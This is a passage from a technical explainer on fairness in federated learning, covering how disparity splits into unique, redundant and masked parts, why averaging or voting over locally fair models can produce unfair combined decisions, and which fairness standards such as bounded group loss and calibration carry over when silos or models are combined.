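- **Masked disparity** is information that appears only when the decision and the silo are known together. It is their measure of local unfairness that cancels out across silos.

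None of the three can be negative, and they add up as follows:

global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

Three loan examples, each with two lenders, isolate one component at a time:

| Lenders and decisions | Global disparity | Local disparity | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of sexes; the model approves all men and no women at both | 1 bit | 1 bit | Unique |
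| One lender has 90% women and the model rejects everyone; the other has 90% men and it approves everyone | 0.53 bits | 0 | Redundant |
| Same mix of sexes; the model approves only men at one and only women at the other | 0 | 1 bit | Masked |

Real cases usually mix unique, redundant and masked disparity, so the split needs an exact definition. The approvals can be distributed over the silos in different ways without changing how many men and how many women are approved overall, or how many of each are at each silo. The unique disparity is the smallest local disparity among all these distributions, so it is the local unfairness that the totals make unavoidable. The redundant disparity is the global disparity minus the unique disparity, and the masked disparity is the local disparity minus the unique disparity.

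### When local fairness is enough

The two equations imply that if local disparity is zero, its unique and masked parts are both zero, so any global disparity is redundant. A locally fair model is therefore globally fair exactly when its redundant disparity is zero. A globally fair model is still locally unfair if it has masked disparity.

Redundant disparity can't exceed I(A;S), the information that a person's silo provides about their sex. If every silo has the same group shares, I(A;S) is zero, and a model that is fair in each silo is also fair overall. Hamman and Dutta point out that organisations usually can't equalise these shares, because their populations are already fixed.

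Redundant disparity is also zero when masked disparity is zero and the overall approval rate is the same at every silo. Equal approval rates alone do not guarantee this, but they are enough for a locally fair model, because its masked disparity is already zero. In the simple limit, equal group shares make the factor D zero, and equal approval rates make the other factor, the spread, zero. Equalising approval rates may reduce accuracy if more people would repay at one bank than at another.

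By the two equations, local disparity is lower than global disparity whenever masked disparity is smaller than redundant disparity, and several of Hamman and Dutta's own experimental results have this pattern. One of the theorems therefore needs a correction, because it gives the condition as "if and only if masked disparity is zero" for local disparity to always be below global. Zero masked disparity is enough to ensure that local disparity is no higher than global, but it isn't necessary.

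### Varying the group shares in census data

Hamman and Dutta tested how the components change with group shares using Adult, a dataset from the 1994 American census in which about a third of the people are women. They divided the data between two silos of equal size and varied women's share at the first from 10% to 66%. For each split, they used federated averaging to train a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Raising the share of women at the first silo lowers it at the second, which has almost no women when the first has 66%.

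These are most of their results, in bits:

| Women at first silo | Global | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0342 | 0.0262 | 0.0000 | 0.0342 | 0.0262 |
| 20% | 0.0364 | 0.0336 | 0.0064 | 0.0301 | 0.0273 |
| 33% (even) | 0.0340 | 0.0340 | 0.0340 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 40% | 0.0319 | 0.0311 | 0.0186 | 0.0133 | 0.0125 |
| 50% | 0.0413 | 0.0368 | 0.0023 | 0.0390 | 0.0345 |
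| 66% | 0.0325 | 0.0185 | 0.0000 | 0.0325 | 0.0185 |

Global disparity stays between about 0.032 and 0.041 bits with no steady trend, which corresponds to a parity gap of at most 24 to 27 points. Accuracy stays between 86% and 87%. Global disparity changes from all unique when the shares are even to all redundant at both ends of the range. Local disparity falls to 0.0185 bits in the last row, just over half its value with even shares.

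A simple calculation suggests that the model did not become fairer within the silos. A hypothetical model that approves 26% of men and 8% of women at both silos has a global disparity of 0.036 bits, whatever the group shares. Its local disparity is also 0.036 with even shares, but 0.029 when the first silo has 10% women and 0.020 when it has 66%. These figures are close to the experimental ones, although the hypothetical model's approval gap is 18 points in every case. In the last case, the second silo has no women to compare with its men, so it adds zero to the local average while still counting as half the data. In this experiment, uneven shares seem mainly to have changed how much disparity local measurement could detect, with much less effect on how the model treated men and women.

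The same calculation shows that the component names don't necessarily describe what caused the disparity. For the imaginary model, the average of the men's and women's approval rates is 17% at both silos, so Kitagawa's between-silo part is zero and the entire gap lies within the silos. Yet with 10% women at the first silo, the unique disparity in the information split is zero, because a different model with no local gap could have produced the same totals by approving about 37% of both sexes at the first silo and 3% at the second. Redundant disparity therefore measures how much of the global disparity could be explained by differences between silos, given the group shares, but doesn't establish that those differences caused it. Similarly, the masked disparity of 0.0262 bits in the first row need not mean that opposite gaps cancelled.

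Hamman and Dutta found the same pattern with ten silos. Unique disparity fell from 0.0376 bits with an even division to 0.0107 bits with an uneven one, while global and local disparity both stayed between 0.037 and 0.039.

### Limits of mutual information as a fairness measure

Mutual information has no sign, so it does not show which group the model favours. It is also far from proportional to the gap. Halving the college's gap from 48 points to 24, while keeping the overall acceptance rate the same, would cut the mutual information from 0.17 bits to 0.04.

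More seriously, mutual information gives little weight to small groups. Suppose a model approves 50% of one group and 20% of another. If the groups are equal in size, the mutual information is 0.073 bits. If the disadvantaged group makes up 1% of the population, it is less than 0.003 bits, although the group's approval rate is still 20%. A silo with few women can therefore have a low local disparity and a large parity gap, so it should also report approval rates and the number of people each rate is based on.

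*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026), which uses mutual information to train fairer models, reports two further difficulties. Values for different fairness standards are not generally on a common scale, so 0.03 bits for statistical parity and 0.03 bits for equal opportunity may not be equally bad. Estimates are also less reliable when data are scarce, which particularly affects small groups and equal opportunity, since the latter uses only qualified people.

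Mutual information can also rank models differently from parity gaps. Monnier and colleagues compared their method with one that directly reduces differences in approval rates, using 20 groups defined by sex and race. At a high fairness setting, their model had lower mutual information, 0.0045 against 0.0054. But the groups' deviations from the overall approval rate added up to 0.191 for their model and 0.081 for the other.

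Splitting the information into components also requires choosing a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to whether two independent sources can share information about a third thing. In an example from *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), the definition that Hamman and Dutta use assigns no unique information to either source, while several others count everything that each source provides on its own as unique. The global and local totals are the same under every definition, so conclusions based on them are safer than conclusions about the components.

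## Combining models trained separately

The gaps described so far are in a single model that every silo uses. If the silos train separately, the federation must combine several models' outputs into one decision for each person. Each silo may have checked its own model on its own people and found no gap, but those checks don't cover the combination, which is a new decision rule.

### Four ways to combine models

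Banks with two or more loan models could use them together in four ways:

1. Averaging predictions: every model judges each applicant, and the applicant's chance of approval is the average of the verdicts. If one of two models approves, the chance is 50%.
2. Voting: every model judges each applicant, and the majority decides.
3. Averaging parameters: the server averages the models' parameters into one new model, as in each round of federated averaging.
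4. Own-silo models: each bank applies only its own model to its own applicants.

Researchers call models that judge together, by averaging predictions or by voting, an ensemble.

When each silo uses its own model, the local gaps are the ones the banks measured. If those gaps are zero, any global gap comes entirely from the between-silo part of Kitagawa's split, as it did at the college. Averaging and voting add a risk, because each model then affects people at silos where nobody tested it.

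When the models' predictions are averaged, the combined gap at a silo is the average of all the models' gaps there. Ten models and ten silos give 100 such gaps, and local testing covers only the ten where a model is tested on people from its own silo.

Voting has no such formula. Suppose three models each approve 30% of men and 30% of women. If they all approve the same men, the majority vote also approves 30% of men. If their decisions on women are independent, a woman gets at least two of the three votes with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The majority vote then approves women about 8 percentage points less often than men, even though each model alone approves the same men and women at equal rates.

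### Two fair models and an unfair average

Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, give an example with two silos of equal size, each half men and half women. (The paper speaks only of groups 0 and 1.) Every applicant has a score x, and the probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). That is 50% for a score of 0, 88% for a score of 2 and 12% for a score of −2. The scores follow normal distributions:

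| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Silo 0 | mean 0, standard deviation 70 | mean 0, standard deviation 70 |
| Silo 1 | mean 3, standard deviation 1 | mean −1, standard deviation 1 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, meaning those with a score above 0. At silo 0, this rule approves half of each sex, so it is already fair and the silo keeps it.

At silo 1 the same rule would approve 99.9% of the men and 15.9% of the women. The silo closes this gap with the smallest loss of accuracy by raising the cut-off for men to 2 and lowering the cut-off for women to −2. Each cut-off is then one standard deviation below the group's average score, so the model approves 84% of each group.

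Both silos now have a model with no local gap. These are the gaps, in percentage points, when each model meets both populations (a positive gap favours men):

| | At silo 0 | At silo 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Silo 0's model | 0 | +84 |
| Silo 1's model | −2 | 0 |

Each silo measured only its own model on its own data, and found a gap of zero. If the federation averages the two models' predictions, the gap is −1 point at silo 0 and +42 points at silo 1. Because group shares are equal, the overall gap is the average of these, about 20 points. Zeng and colleagues give 21 because their approximation ignores the small gap at silo 0.

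Averaging parameters does slightly worse. A model here is a pair of cut-offs, so the averaged model has cut-offs of 1 for men and −1 for women. At silo 1 it approves 98% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of 48 points. The result also depends on how the cut-offs are stored. If each were stored as a probability of repayment instead of a score, the averages would be 69% for men and 31% for women, and the gap at silo 1 would be 56 points, even though the two original models would make the same decisions as before.

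With only two models, a vote needs a rule for ties. The federation could approve an applicant if both models do, or if either does. At silo 1, requiring both approvals produces a gap of 68 points, and requiring only one produces a gap of 16 points.

Silo 1's model would have been fair at both banks. If both used it, the gap would be −2 points at silo 0, zero at silo 1 and −1 overall. Switching would change only about 1% of decisions at silo 0, because few of its applicants score between −2 and 2. The banks could have discovered this by exchanging models and testing each one on their own applicants.

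### Adding uneven group shares

Equal group shares rule out a between-silo gap in this example when each bank uses its own model. Now keep the two models fixed, but put 90% of the men in silo 1 and 90% of the women in silo 0. The last column shows the new overall gap:

| Method | Gap at silo 0 | Gap at silo 1 | Overall, equal shares | Overall, uneven shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-silo models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
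| Average the predictions | −1 | 42 | 20 | 37 |
| Average the cut-offs | −1 | 48 | 23 | 42 |
| Approve if both models do | −1 | 68 | 34 | 34 |
| Approve if either model does | −1 | 16 | 7 | 40 |

When each silo uses its own model, the new gap is calculated as in the college example, by multiplying the difference in weights (0.8) by the difference in approval rates (34 points), which gives about 27 points. When predictions are averaged, the gap is 37 points, which Kitagawa's formula splits into 20 within the silos and 17 between them. Approving an applicant only if both models agree gives the same overall gap as before, because that rule approves about half of all applicants at each silo, so the uneven shares have almost no effect.

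In practice, silo 1 would retrain its model after such a change. Its applicants would be 90% men, so it would lose the least accuracy by moving the women's cut-off much further than the men's to equalise approval rates. The new cut-offs would be about 0.2 for men and −3.8 for women, and the model would approve 99.7% of each group. Averaging its predictions with silo 0's would then produce an overall gap of 43 points instead of 37.

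### When a local correction makes the combination less fair

Zeng and colleagues also study a pair of silos in which all the standard deviations are 1. The average scores are 3 for men and 5 for women at silo 0, and 1 for men and −1 for women at silo 1. Group shares are again equal.

At silo 0, a cut-off of 0 approves 99.9% of the men and practically all the women, a gap of about 0.1 percentage points. Removing the gap completely takes a large change to the model, to cut-offs of −1 for men and 1 for women, because so few of the silo's applicants score near 0 that small shifts in the cut-offs change hardly any decisions.

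Many of silo 1's applicants score in that range. Silo 0's corrected model would approve 98% of the men there and 2% of the women. Silo 1's own fair model has cut-offs of 1 for men and −1 for women. Averaging the predictions of the two locally fair models gives an overall gap of 23 points. If silo 0 had not corrected its tiny gap, the overall gap would have been 16 points.

Silo 1's correction helps, since the overall gap would be 34 points without any corrections. Silo 0's correction does damage because a fairness requirement restricts a model only where the silo has people. Elsewhere, the model can be extremely unfair without affecting any local figure. A tolerance of 1 point would have prevented the damage here, because silo 0 would have had no reason to change its model.

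### What Zeng and colleagues prove

The examples belong to a theory that compares three procedures by the smallest overall statistical parity gap each can reach:

- a one-off ensemble that averages the predictions of locally fair models
- federated averaging with locally fair training
- pooled training with a fairness requirement on everyone's data together

Zeng and colleagues conclude that, under certain conditions, federated averaging can reach a smaller gap than the ensemble, and that pooled training can reach a smaller one still. They assume that the silos are equally large, each person has a single score, and a given score implies the same chance of a good outcome in every silo. They also assume that each silo knows its population exactly, so there is no sampling error.

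The comparison between the ensemble and federated averaging requires equal group shares. With two silos, the proof also requires that their most accurate unconstrained models favour different groups. When the silos tighten their fairness requirements, the ensemble must still favour the group that the unconstrained model favours overall. Under these conditions, the ensemble's overall gap cannot fall below some value above zero, however strict or loose each silo sets its requirement.

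The first example is a borderline case because silo 0's unconstrained model favours neither group. The overall gap still has a positive minimum, since a stricter requirement at silo 0 changes nothing when its model is already fair, and a looser one at silo 1 only widens the gap. Numerical calculations also gave a positive minimum in two other cases, including one where both silos favour the same group.

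According to the theory, federated averaging can reach zero unfairness under the same conditions. This is because it produces a single model, and a model that is fair in each organisation is also fair overall when group shares are equal.

The proof that pooled training can do better uses an extreme case in which each silo has members of only one group. No silo then has a local gap to correct, so locally fair training has no effect, and federated averaging produces the same model as it would without a fairness constraint. Pooled training has data on both groups and can equalise their rates. Zeng and colleagues say pooled training has this advantage for some distributions but not all.

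The two proofs therefore apply to different situations. With equal group shares, federated averaging and pooled training can both reach a gap of zero. The paper leaves open whether federated averaging always beats the ensemble when shares are unequal. In numerical solutions for two silos, pooled training beat federated averaging, which beat the ensemble, and the differences grew as the group shares became more unequal.

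When the ensemble and pooled training must meet the same limit on the overall gap, they are equally accurate if the most accurate unconstrained model already meets that limit. Otherwise, the ensemble is less accurate if the silos have different group shares or if their unconstrained models favour different groups. If the silos have the same group shares and their unconstrained models favour the same group, the ensemble is as accurate as pooled training until the limit falls below a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the ensemble is less accurate unless the silos' perfectly fair models are identical.

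### Why real federated averaging may fall short

The theory treats federated averaging as a search for the most accurate single model that meets every silo's fairness requirement. To justify this, Zeng and colleagues rely on an existing proof that federated averaging converges to the best solution. Among other things, that proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point. Neural network losses generally do not have this shape.

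The theory also allows any decision rule, including rules that no bank would adopt. In the first example, no rule with one cut-off for men and one for women is exactly fair at both silos. Fairness requires the same cut-off for both sexes at silo 0, but a cut-off 4 higher for men at silo 1. One rule that is very nearly fair at both silos approves women who score above −2, men who score above 2, and men who score between −5 and −1. It rejects men who score between −1 and 2, although they are more likely to repay than some of the men it approves.

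In each round, the server averages the models' parameters, as in the example with cut-offs of 1 and −1. Each silo can correct the shared model again in later rounds, but the server then averages those corrections too, and the standard procedure does not include a test of whether the result is fair. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmarks, locally fair federated averaging sometimes did worse than ordinary federated averaging. They attribute this to the possibility that an average of fair models may not be fair.

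### Joining fair decisions with "and" and "or"

In Zeng and colleagues' examples, the models fail on people their makers never tested them on. Combinations can also be unfair when every part is fair on the same people. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies this problem, mainly for individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of a favourable outcome. It also extends the results to group fairness.

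Dwork and Ilvento use college admission as an example. A student may mainly care about getting into at least one college, so the outcome combines the colleges' decisions with "or". If a place is useless without financial aid, the student needs both admission and aid, so the outcome combines those two decisions with "and". Dwork and Ilvento conclude that combining fair decisions does not in general guarantee a fair result, although in some cases an "or" of fair decisions is fair.

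Approval rates show how this can happen. Suppose two lenders judge the same applicants, and each approves 50% of the men and 50% of the women. The lenders approve the same men, but their decisions about women are unrelated:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by at least one lender | 50% | 75% |
| Approved by both lenders | 50% | 25% |

Women are 25 percentage points more likely than men to get at least one loan, but 25 points less likely to get both. Neither lender could detect this from its own figures, because the difference depends on how much the two lenders' approvals overlap.

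Dwork and Ilvento point out that parts which seem unfair can also form a fair whole if the designer combines them carefully. For instance, one lender might approve 60% of men and 40% of women, while another approves 40% of men and 60% of women. If their decisions are unrelated, 76% of each sex get at least one approval and 24% get both. A regulator who required parity from each lender would reject both, even though together they approve men and women at the same rates. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts alone cannot safely establish whether a system is fair.

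Dwork and Ilvento also study decisions that compete for the same person. For example, two people who are equally qualified for a job might visit a website that shows each visitor one advertisement. The employer bids for each of them with probability 0.5. A grocery company bids for the first visitor with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, because the first buys more groceries. If the grocery company wins whenever both bid, the first visitor sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. Each advertiser treated the visitors fairly by the standards of its own task, but the combined result is unfair to the first visitor. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, this can happen with any two tasks, whatever rule settles the ties.

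The simplest proposed remedy is to choose one task at random first and then run only that task's classifier. If the tasks are equally likely to be chosen, each visitor sees the job advertisement with probability 0.25.

Averaging two models' predictions amounts to the same kind of lottery, since it gives each applicant the result of a model chosen at random. The lottery works for Dwork and Ilvento because each classifier is fair across the whole population, but it fails in Zeng and colleagues' example, where each model is fair only at its own silo. A federation could average predictions without creating a parity gap if every model had first passed a fairness test at every silo. Passing these tests would not be enough if the federation combined predictions by voting or with "and" or "or".

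### Merging fine-tuned models

Outside federated learning, developers often combine models by merging them. They fine-tune (train further) copies of one large pre-trained model on different data, then combine the copies' parameters. A common method subtracts the original parameters from each copy's parameters, multiplies the differences by chosen coefficients, and adds the results to the original parameters. This is close to a single round of federated averaging, in which the silos also start from shared parameters.

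Many merging methods use only the models' parameters and no data. Xu, Li and Zhang (2025) prove in *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation* that any such method can fail badly. For a suitable task and any two different models, there are two datasets such that each model is nearly perfect on its own dataset, but the merged model has an arbitrarily large loss on the two combined. This happens even though some other model would be nearly perfect on both.

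A small example shows why. Two models predict a number by multiplying each of two features by a weight and adding the results. The first model's weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1). Here are two possible pairs of datasets:

| | First model's data | Second model's data | Merged weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | features (1, 0), outcome 1 | features (0, 1), outcome 1 | (1, 1) |
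| Case 2 | features (0, 1), outcome 0 | features (1, 0), outcome 0 | (0, 0) |

In both cases, each model is perfect on its own data. A method that uses only the weights receives the same input in both cases and must return the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one. Simple averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong in both.

Xu and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and does not contradict the practical success of merging without data. Their theorems concern loss, not fairness. But the difficulty also applies to fairness, because the merged model's gap depends on which people each silo serves, and the parameters do not reveal this.

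Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) do measure group fairness in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA2-7B to detect hate speech, one for each gender or racial group in a dataset of 6,898 short texts. They then merged the copies and measured statistical parity and equalized odds. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on all the groups' texts, merging did not consistently make the model less fair, though some groups did slightly worse. Some groups were very small, with only 114 texts for non-binary people and 138 for Pacific Islanders.

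Merging can also improve average performance while widening the gaps between groups. Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterCorrect*, adapted a speech-recognition model to 18 demographic groups and merged the results. All five merging methods reduced the share of words the model got wrong, from 7.38% to between 6.38% and 6.77%. They then added corrections for people who belong to two of the groups at once. The most accurate version got 5.13% of words wrong, and the average error rate across age groups fell from 7.07% to 4.71%. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was larger than in the original model, and so was the gap between socioeconomic groups. Most of the other versions narrowed these gaps.

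Neither study reproduces the situation of banks in a federation. The researchers had data from every group and used it to choose how to merge the models. Each model had specialised in one group, and none had been trained for fairness at a silo with several groups.

With access to such data, developers can choose a combination of models for its fairness. In *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, Zhao and Ng (2026) average the predictions of an accurate model and a simpler one. They choose the weights, which may differ between applicants, to keep the combined predictions close to the accurate model's while reducing the gap between groups. In tests on eight real datasets, this method could reduce group gaps, with an adjustable loss of performance.

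The same idea would work in Zeng and colleagues' first example. Giving silo 0's model a weight of about 3% and silo 1's model 97% brings the overall gap to zero and leaves a 2-point gap at each silo, in opposite directions. Weighting by number of records, as federated averaging does, would give each model 50%. The banks would have to run both models on both sets of applicants and report the approval rates by sex to find the better weights.

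## Fairness standards that survive combination

A federation can lose statistical parity when it combines its silos' populations or averages their models. Some other standards are more robust. The table shows whether a standard that holds in every silo also holds for the combined population, and whether one that holds for each separate model also holds for their average.

| Standard | One model meets it at every silo: does it hold overall? | Each model meets it only at its own silo: does the average meet it? | All models meet it on the same people: does the average meet it there? |
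|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates between groups | No | No | Yes |
| The same fixed rate for every group at every silo | Yes | No | Yes |
| A ceiling on each group's loss | Yes | No | Yes, for convex losses |
| Scores calibrated within each group | Yes | No | No |
| Equal precision between groups | No | No | No |
| Individual fairness | Only if it also holds for pairs from different silos | No | Yes, if it holds for all pairs |

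"Average" here means an average of the models' predictions. Averaging the models' parameters gives the same result when each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, but not with neural networks. A "yes" in the last column therefore doesn't guarantee that the standard survives federated averaging, which averages parameters.

The first two rows follow from the mixture formula, in which a group's overall rate is an average of its silo rates. Equal rates within each silo don't guarantee equal overall rates, because the rate that men and women share can be 20% at one silo and 80% at another. But if every silo must approve 80% of the repayers of each sex, both overall rates are 80%, however men and women are distributed across the silos. Fixing the approval rate for all applicants would also work, but it may reduce accuracy when repayment rates differ between banks.

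### Ceilings on each group's loss

Bounded group loss sets a maximum, ζ, on the average loss of each group:

E[loss | A=a] ≤ ζ, for every group a

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu proposed this standard in 2019 for data held in one place, and Hu, Wu and Smith adapted it to federated learning in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (2022). A model that meets the standard in each organisation also meets it on their combined data, because an average of numbers below a ceiling is also below it. If a model misjudges 6% of the women at one bank and 10% at another, its error rate for women across both banks is between 6% and 10%.

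Hu and colleagues also define a conditional version, with a separate ceiling for each true outcome:

E[loss | A=a, Y=y] ≤ ζ_y, for every group a and outcome y

If the loss counts errors, a ceiling of 10% for y = 1 means the model approves at least 90% of the repayers in every group at every silo. The equal opportunity gap is then at most 10 percentage points, both locally and globally, however the groups are distributed across silos.

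A limit on the average error across all organisations does not keep each one within that limit. In *When Average Calibration Fails*, Shahid (2026) used a model that outlines brain tumours in scans from 20 hospitals, and chose a single threshold so that the model would miss at most 10% of a patient's tumour on average. About 8 of the 20 hospitals exceeded 10%, and the worst reached 17.8%. The same arithmetic applies to demographic groups. Choosing a separate threshold for each hospital left only one or two above the limit, but the marked regions grew to 83 times the size of the tumours. Small hospitals caused this growth, because the method adds a safety margin of 1/(n+1) for n scans. With five scans the margin is 17%, which exceeds the 10% limit. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) gives a similar warning about pooled calibration, and advises researchers to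 specify whether a result concerns a random person from all sites, one named site or each site separately.

Local ceilings can also be stricter than necessary to meet a global ceiling. Suppose women's loss is 0.35 at one bank and 0.15 at another with the same number of women. Their average loss is 0.25, which meets a global ceiling of 0.30, but a local ceiling of 0.30 would force the first bank to reduce its loss for women, which may reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on census employment records from 50 states, criminal reoffending records and photographs of celebrities. On all three datasets, a global ceiling gave a better combination of accuracy and loss for the worst-served group than ceilings applied in each silo.

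### Minimax group fairness

A ceiling has to be realistic, since no model may be able to meet a low one. Minimax group fairness avoids choosing a number. It looks for the model whose worst-served group has the lowest possible loss:

min over models h of max over groups a of E[loss of h | A=a]

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, apply this to the groups' losses across all silos. Each silo reports its loss for each group, and the server averages each group's losses, weighted by the number of that group's members at each silo.

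If no group's loss exceeds 0.30 at any silo, none exceeds 0.30 overall. However, a model that is minimax-optimal at every silo may not be optimal overall. Suppose a model is minimax-optimal at each of two banks, with a loss of 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women at the first and the reverse at the second. If each group is split equally between the banks, both have an overall loss of 0.20. Another model might have losses of 0.31 and 0 instead of 0.30 and 0.10. It is slightly worse for the worst-served group at each bank, but both groups' overall loss is only 0.155.

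Papadaki and colleagues also examine when protecting the worst-served silo protects the worst-served group. If every bank's customers are half men and half women, weighting some banks more heavily in training can't raise women's share of the total weight above half. If one bank serves only women and another only men, changing the banks' weights can give women any share, and the two goals coincide. In experiments with 40 silos, a method that minimises the worst silo's loss matched their method, FedMinMax, only when each silo held a single group.

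Their analysis assumes that each group's data follow the same distribution at every silo. A fixed model would then approve the same share of women everywhere, so even statistical parity would carry over. The argument for ceilings does not depend on this assumption.

### Does a ceiling allow too much inequality?

If each group's error rate can be at most 10%, a model that misjudges 1% of men and 10% of women passes. The gap in error rates can't exceed 10 points, but the gap in approval rates can be much larger. If 60% of men and 40% of women would repay, a model that makes no errors has a 20-point gap in approval rates.

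Supporters of ceilings reply that a model can reach equality by making the better-served group worse off. Hu and colleagues note that when one group is harder to predict, requiring equal losses may needlessly reduce accuracy for another. Papadaki and colleagues make a similar case for the minimax standard, which lowers a group's performance only when necessary to help the worst-served group. This argument is convincing for medical diagnosis, where an accurate diagnosis for one patient does not harm another. It is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of loans or jobs, because a more accurate model for men may put women at a disadvantage.

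In practice, ceilings may also narrow the gaps. Hu and colleagues compared their method, on the census and reoffending records, with three others designed to reduce statistical parity or equal opportunity gaps. Their method achieved a similar or better balance between those gaps and accuracy.

### Averaging models that each meet a ceiling

When each model meets a ceiling only at its own silo, the average of the models can have a large loss. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, proves this with an example that also works for loans. Everyone who applies to the first bank would repay, and its model approves everyone. Nobody who applies to the second would repay, and its model rejects everyone. Each model therefore has zero loss at its own bank. If the first model gets weight z in the average, the loss is 1 − z at the first bank and z at the second. With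 banks of equal size, the overall loss is 0.5 for any z.

The average can also favour one group. Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply, 90% of the men to the first bank and 90% of the women to the second. The banks then have 280 and 120 applicants, so weighting by number of records gives z = 0.7. The men's loss is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, and the women's is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66.

If every model stays within the ceiling at every silo, their average does too, provided the loss is convex. Convexity means the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Most of the usual training losses are convex.

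Mansour and colleagues propose an alternative that does not require each model to work everywhere. The weight of model k depends on the applicant's features x:

weight of model k = λ_k D_k(x) / Σ_j λ_j D_j(x)

where λ_k is silo k's share of all applicants and D_k(x) is how common those features are at silo k. The weight is therefore the probability that someone with these features applied to silo k. They prove that the combined loss then stays below the ceiling. If the features include sex, the same proof works for men and women separately. The practical difficulty is that the banks must estimate D_k and share it, which reveals something about their customers. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) extends the approach to cases where people with the same features can have different outcomes.

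### Calibrated scores and equal precision

If scores are calibrated within each group at every bank, they are also calibrated within each group across all the banks combined. For example, if 70% of the women who score 0.7 repay at each bank, 70% of them repay overall, because the overall rate is an average of the banks' rates. Calibration compares each group's repayment rate with the score, which has the same meaning at every bank.

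Equal precision, which Wang and colleagues call "well-calibration", compares the shares of approved men and approved women who repay only with each other. Their proof that it may not carry over does not apply to calibrated scores. In the next example, every approved applicant scores 0.9 at Bank 1 and 0.6 at Bank 2:

| | Men approved | Of whom repay | Women approved | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
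| Bank 1 (score 0.9) | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Bank 2 (score 0.6) | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Both | 100 | 87 (87%) | 100 | 63 (63%) |

Precision is equal for men and women at each bank but differs by 24 points overall. The scores are calibrated throughout, since 90% of the men and 90% of the women who score 0.9 repay, as do 60% of the men and 60% of the women who score 0.6.

The same numbers show why averaging does not preserve equal precision. If the two rows describe two models applied to the same applicants, and a coin toss determines which one is used, precision is again 87% for men and 63% for women.

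### Why averaging spoils calibration

Calibrated scores have the opposite weakness. They stay calibrated when silos are combined, but usually not when models are averaged. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

Suppose half of 1,000 applicants would repay. One model uses income and the other uses past debts. Each gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of the repayers and 20% of the others, and a score of 0.2 to everyone else. Each model is calibrated. If their mistakes are unrelated, the averages are:

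| Scores from the two models | Average | Applicants | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 340 | 94% |
| One of each | 0.5 | 320 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 340 | 6% |

Two separate pieces of good news are stronger evidence than one, but the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is still 0.8.

A short calculation shows that this happens in general. If a score p is calibrated, the average of Y × p equals the average of p². Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' calibrated scores, and let q = (p₁ + p₂)/2. The average of Y × q is then half the average of p₁² plus half the average of p₂². The average of q² is smaller than this by a quarter of the average of (p₁ − p₂)², so q can be calibrated only if the models give practically everyone the same score.

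*Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that averaging tends to pull scores towards the middle, which can help if the original models were overconfident. Otherwise the federation has to recalibrate after combining. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025) develops ways to do this without pooling the data. One replaces the scores in each range with the observed frequency of the outcome in that range, and another rescales all the scores by a common factor before converting them to probabilities. To restore calibration within groups, the banks would also have to count outcomes by group.

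### Multicalibration

A model can be calibrated by sex and still treat people badly. If 40% of women would repay, a model can give every woman a score of 0.4 and be perfectly calibrated for women. With a cut-off of 0.5, it rejects every woman, including those who would repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses this weakness to motivate multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so the collection can include women, people with permanent jobs, and women with permanent jobs.

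A federation can include its silos among the groups, but it also needs the combinations of silo and sex. Suppose every applicant scores 0.5, the banks have equal numbers of men and women, and these are the shares who repay:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Bank 2 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both banks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score is calibrated for men, for women and for each bank, but it is too high for women at Bank 1 and too low for women at Bank 2. If the list includes each sex at each bank, a score that is calibrated for all four groups is also calibrated for any larger group made up of them.

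A training procedure can start from any model, find a group and a score where the observed frequency differs too much from the score, shift those scores to match the frequency, and repeat. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such corrections need not make the model less accurate, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities, because the true probabilities are calibrated in every group. By contrast, requiring equal error rates across groups can make a model less accurate.

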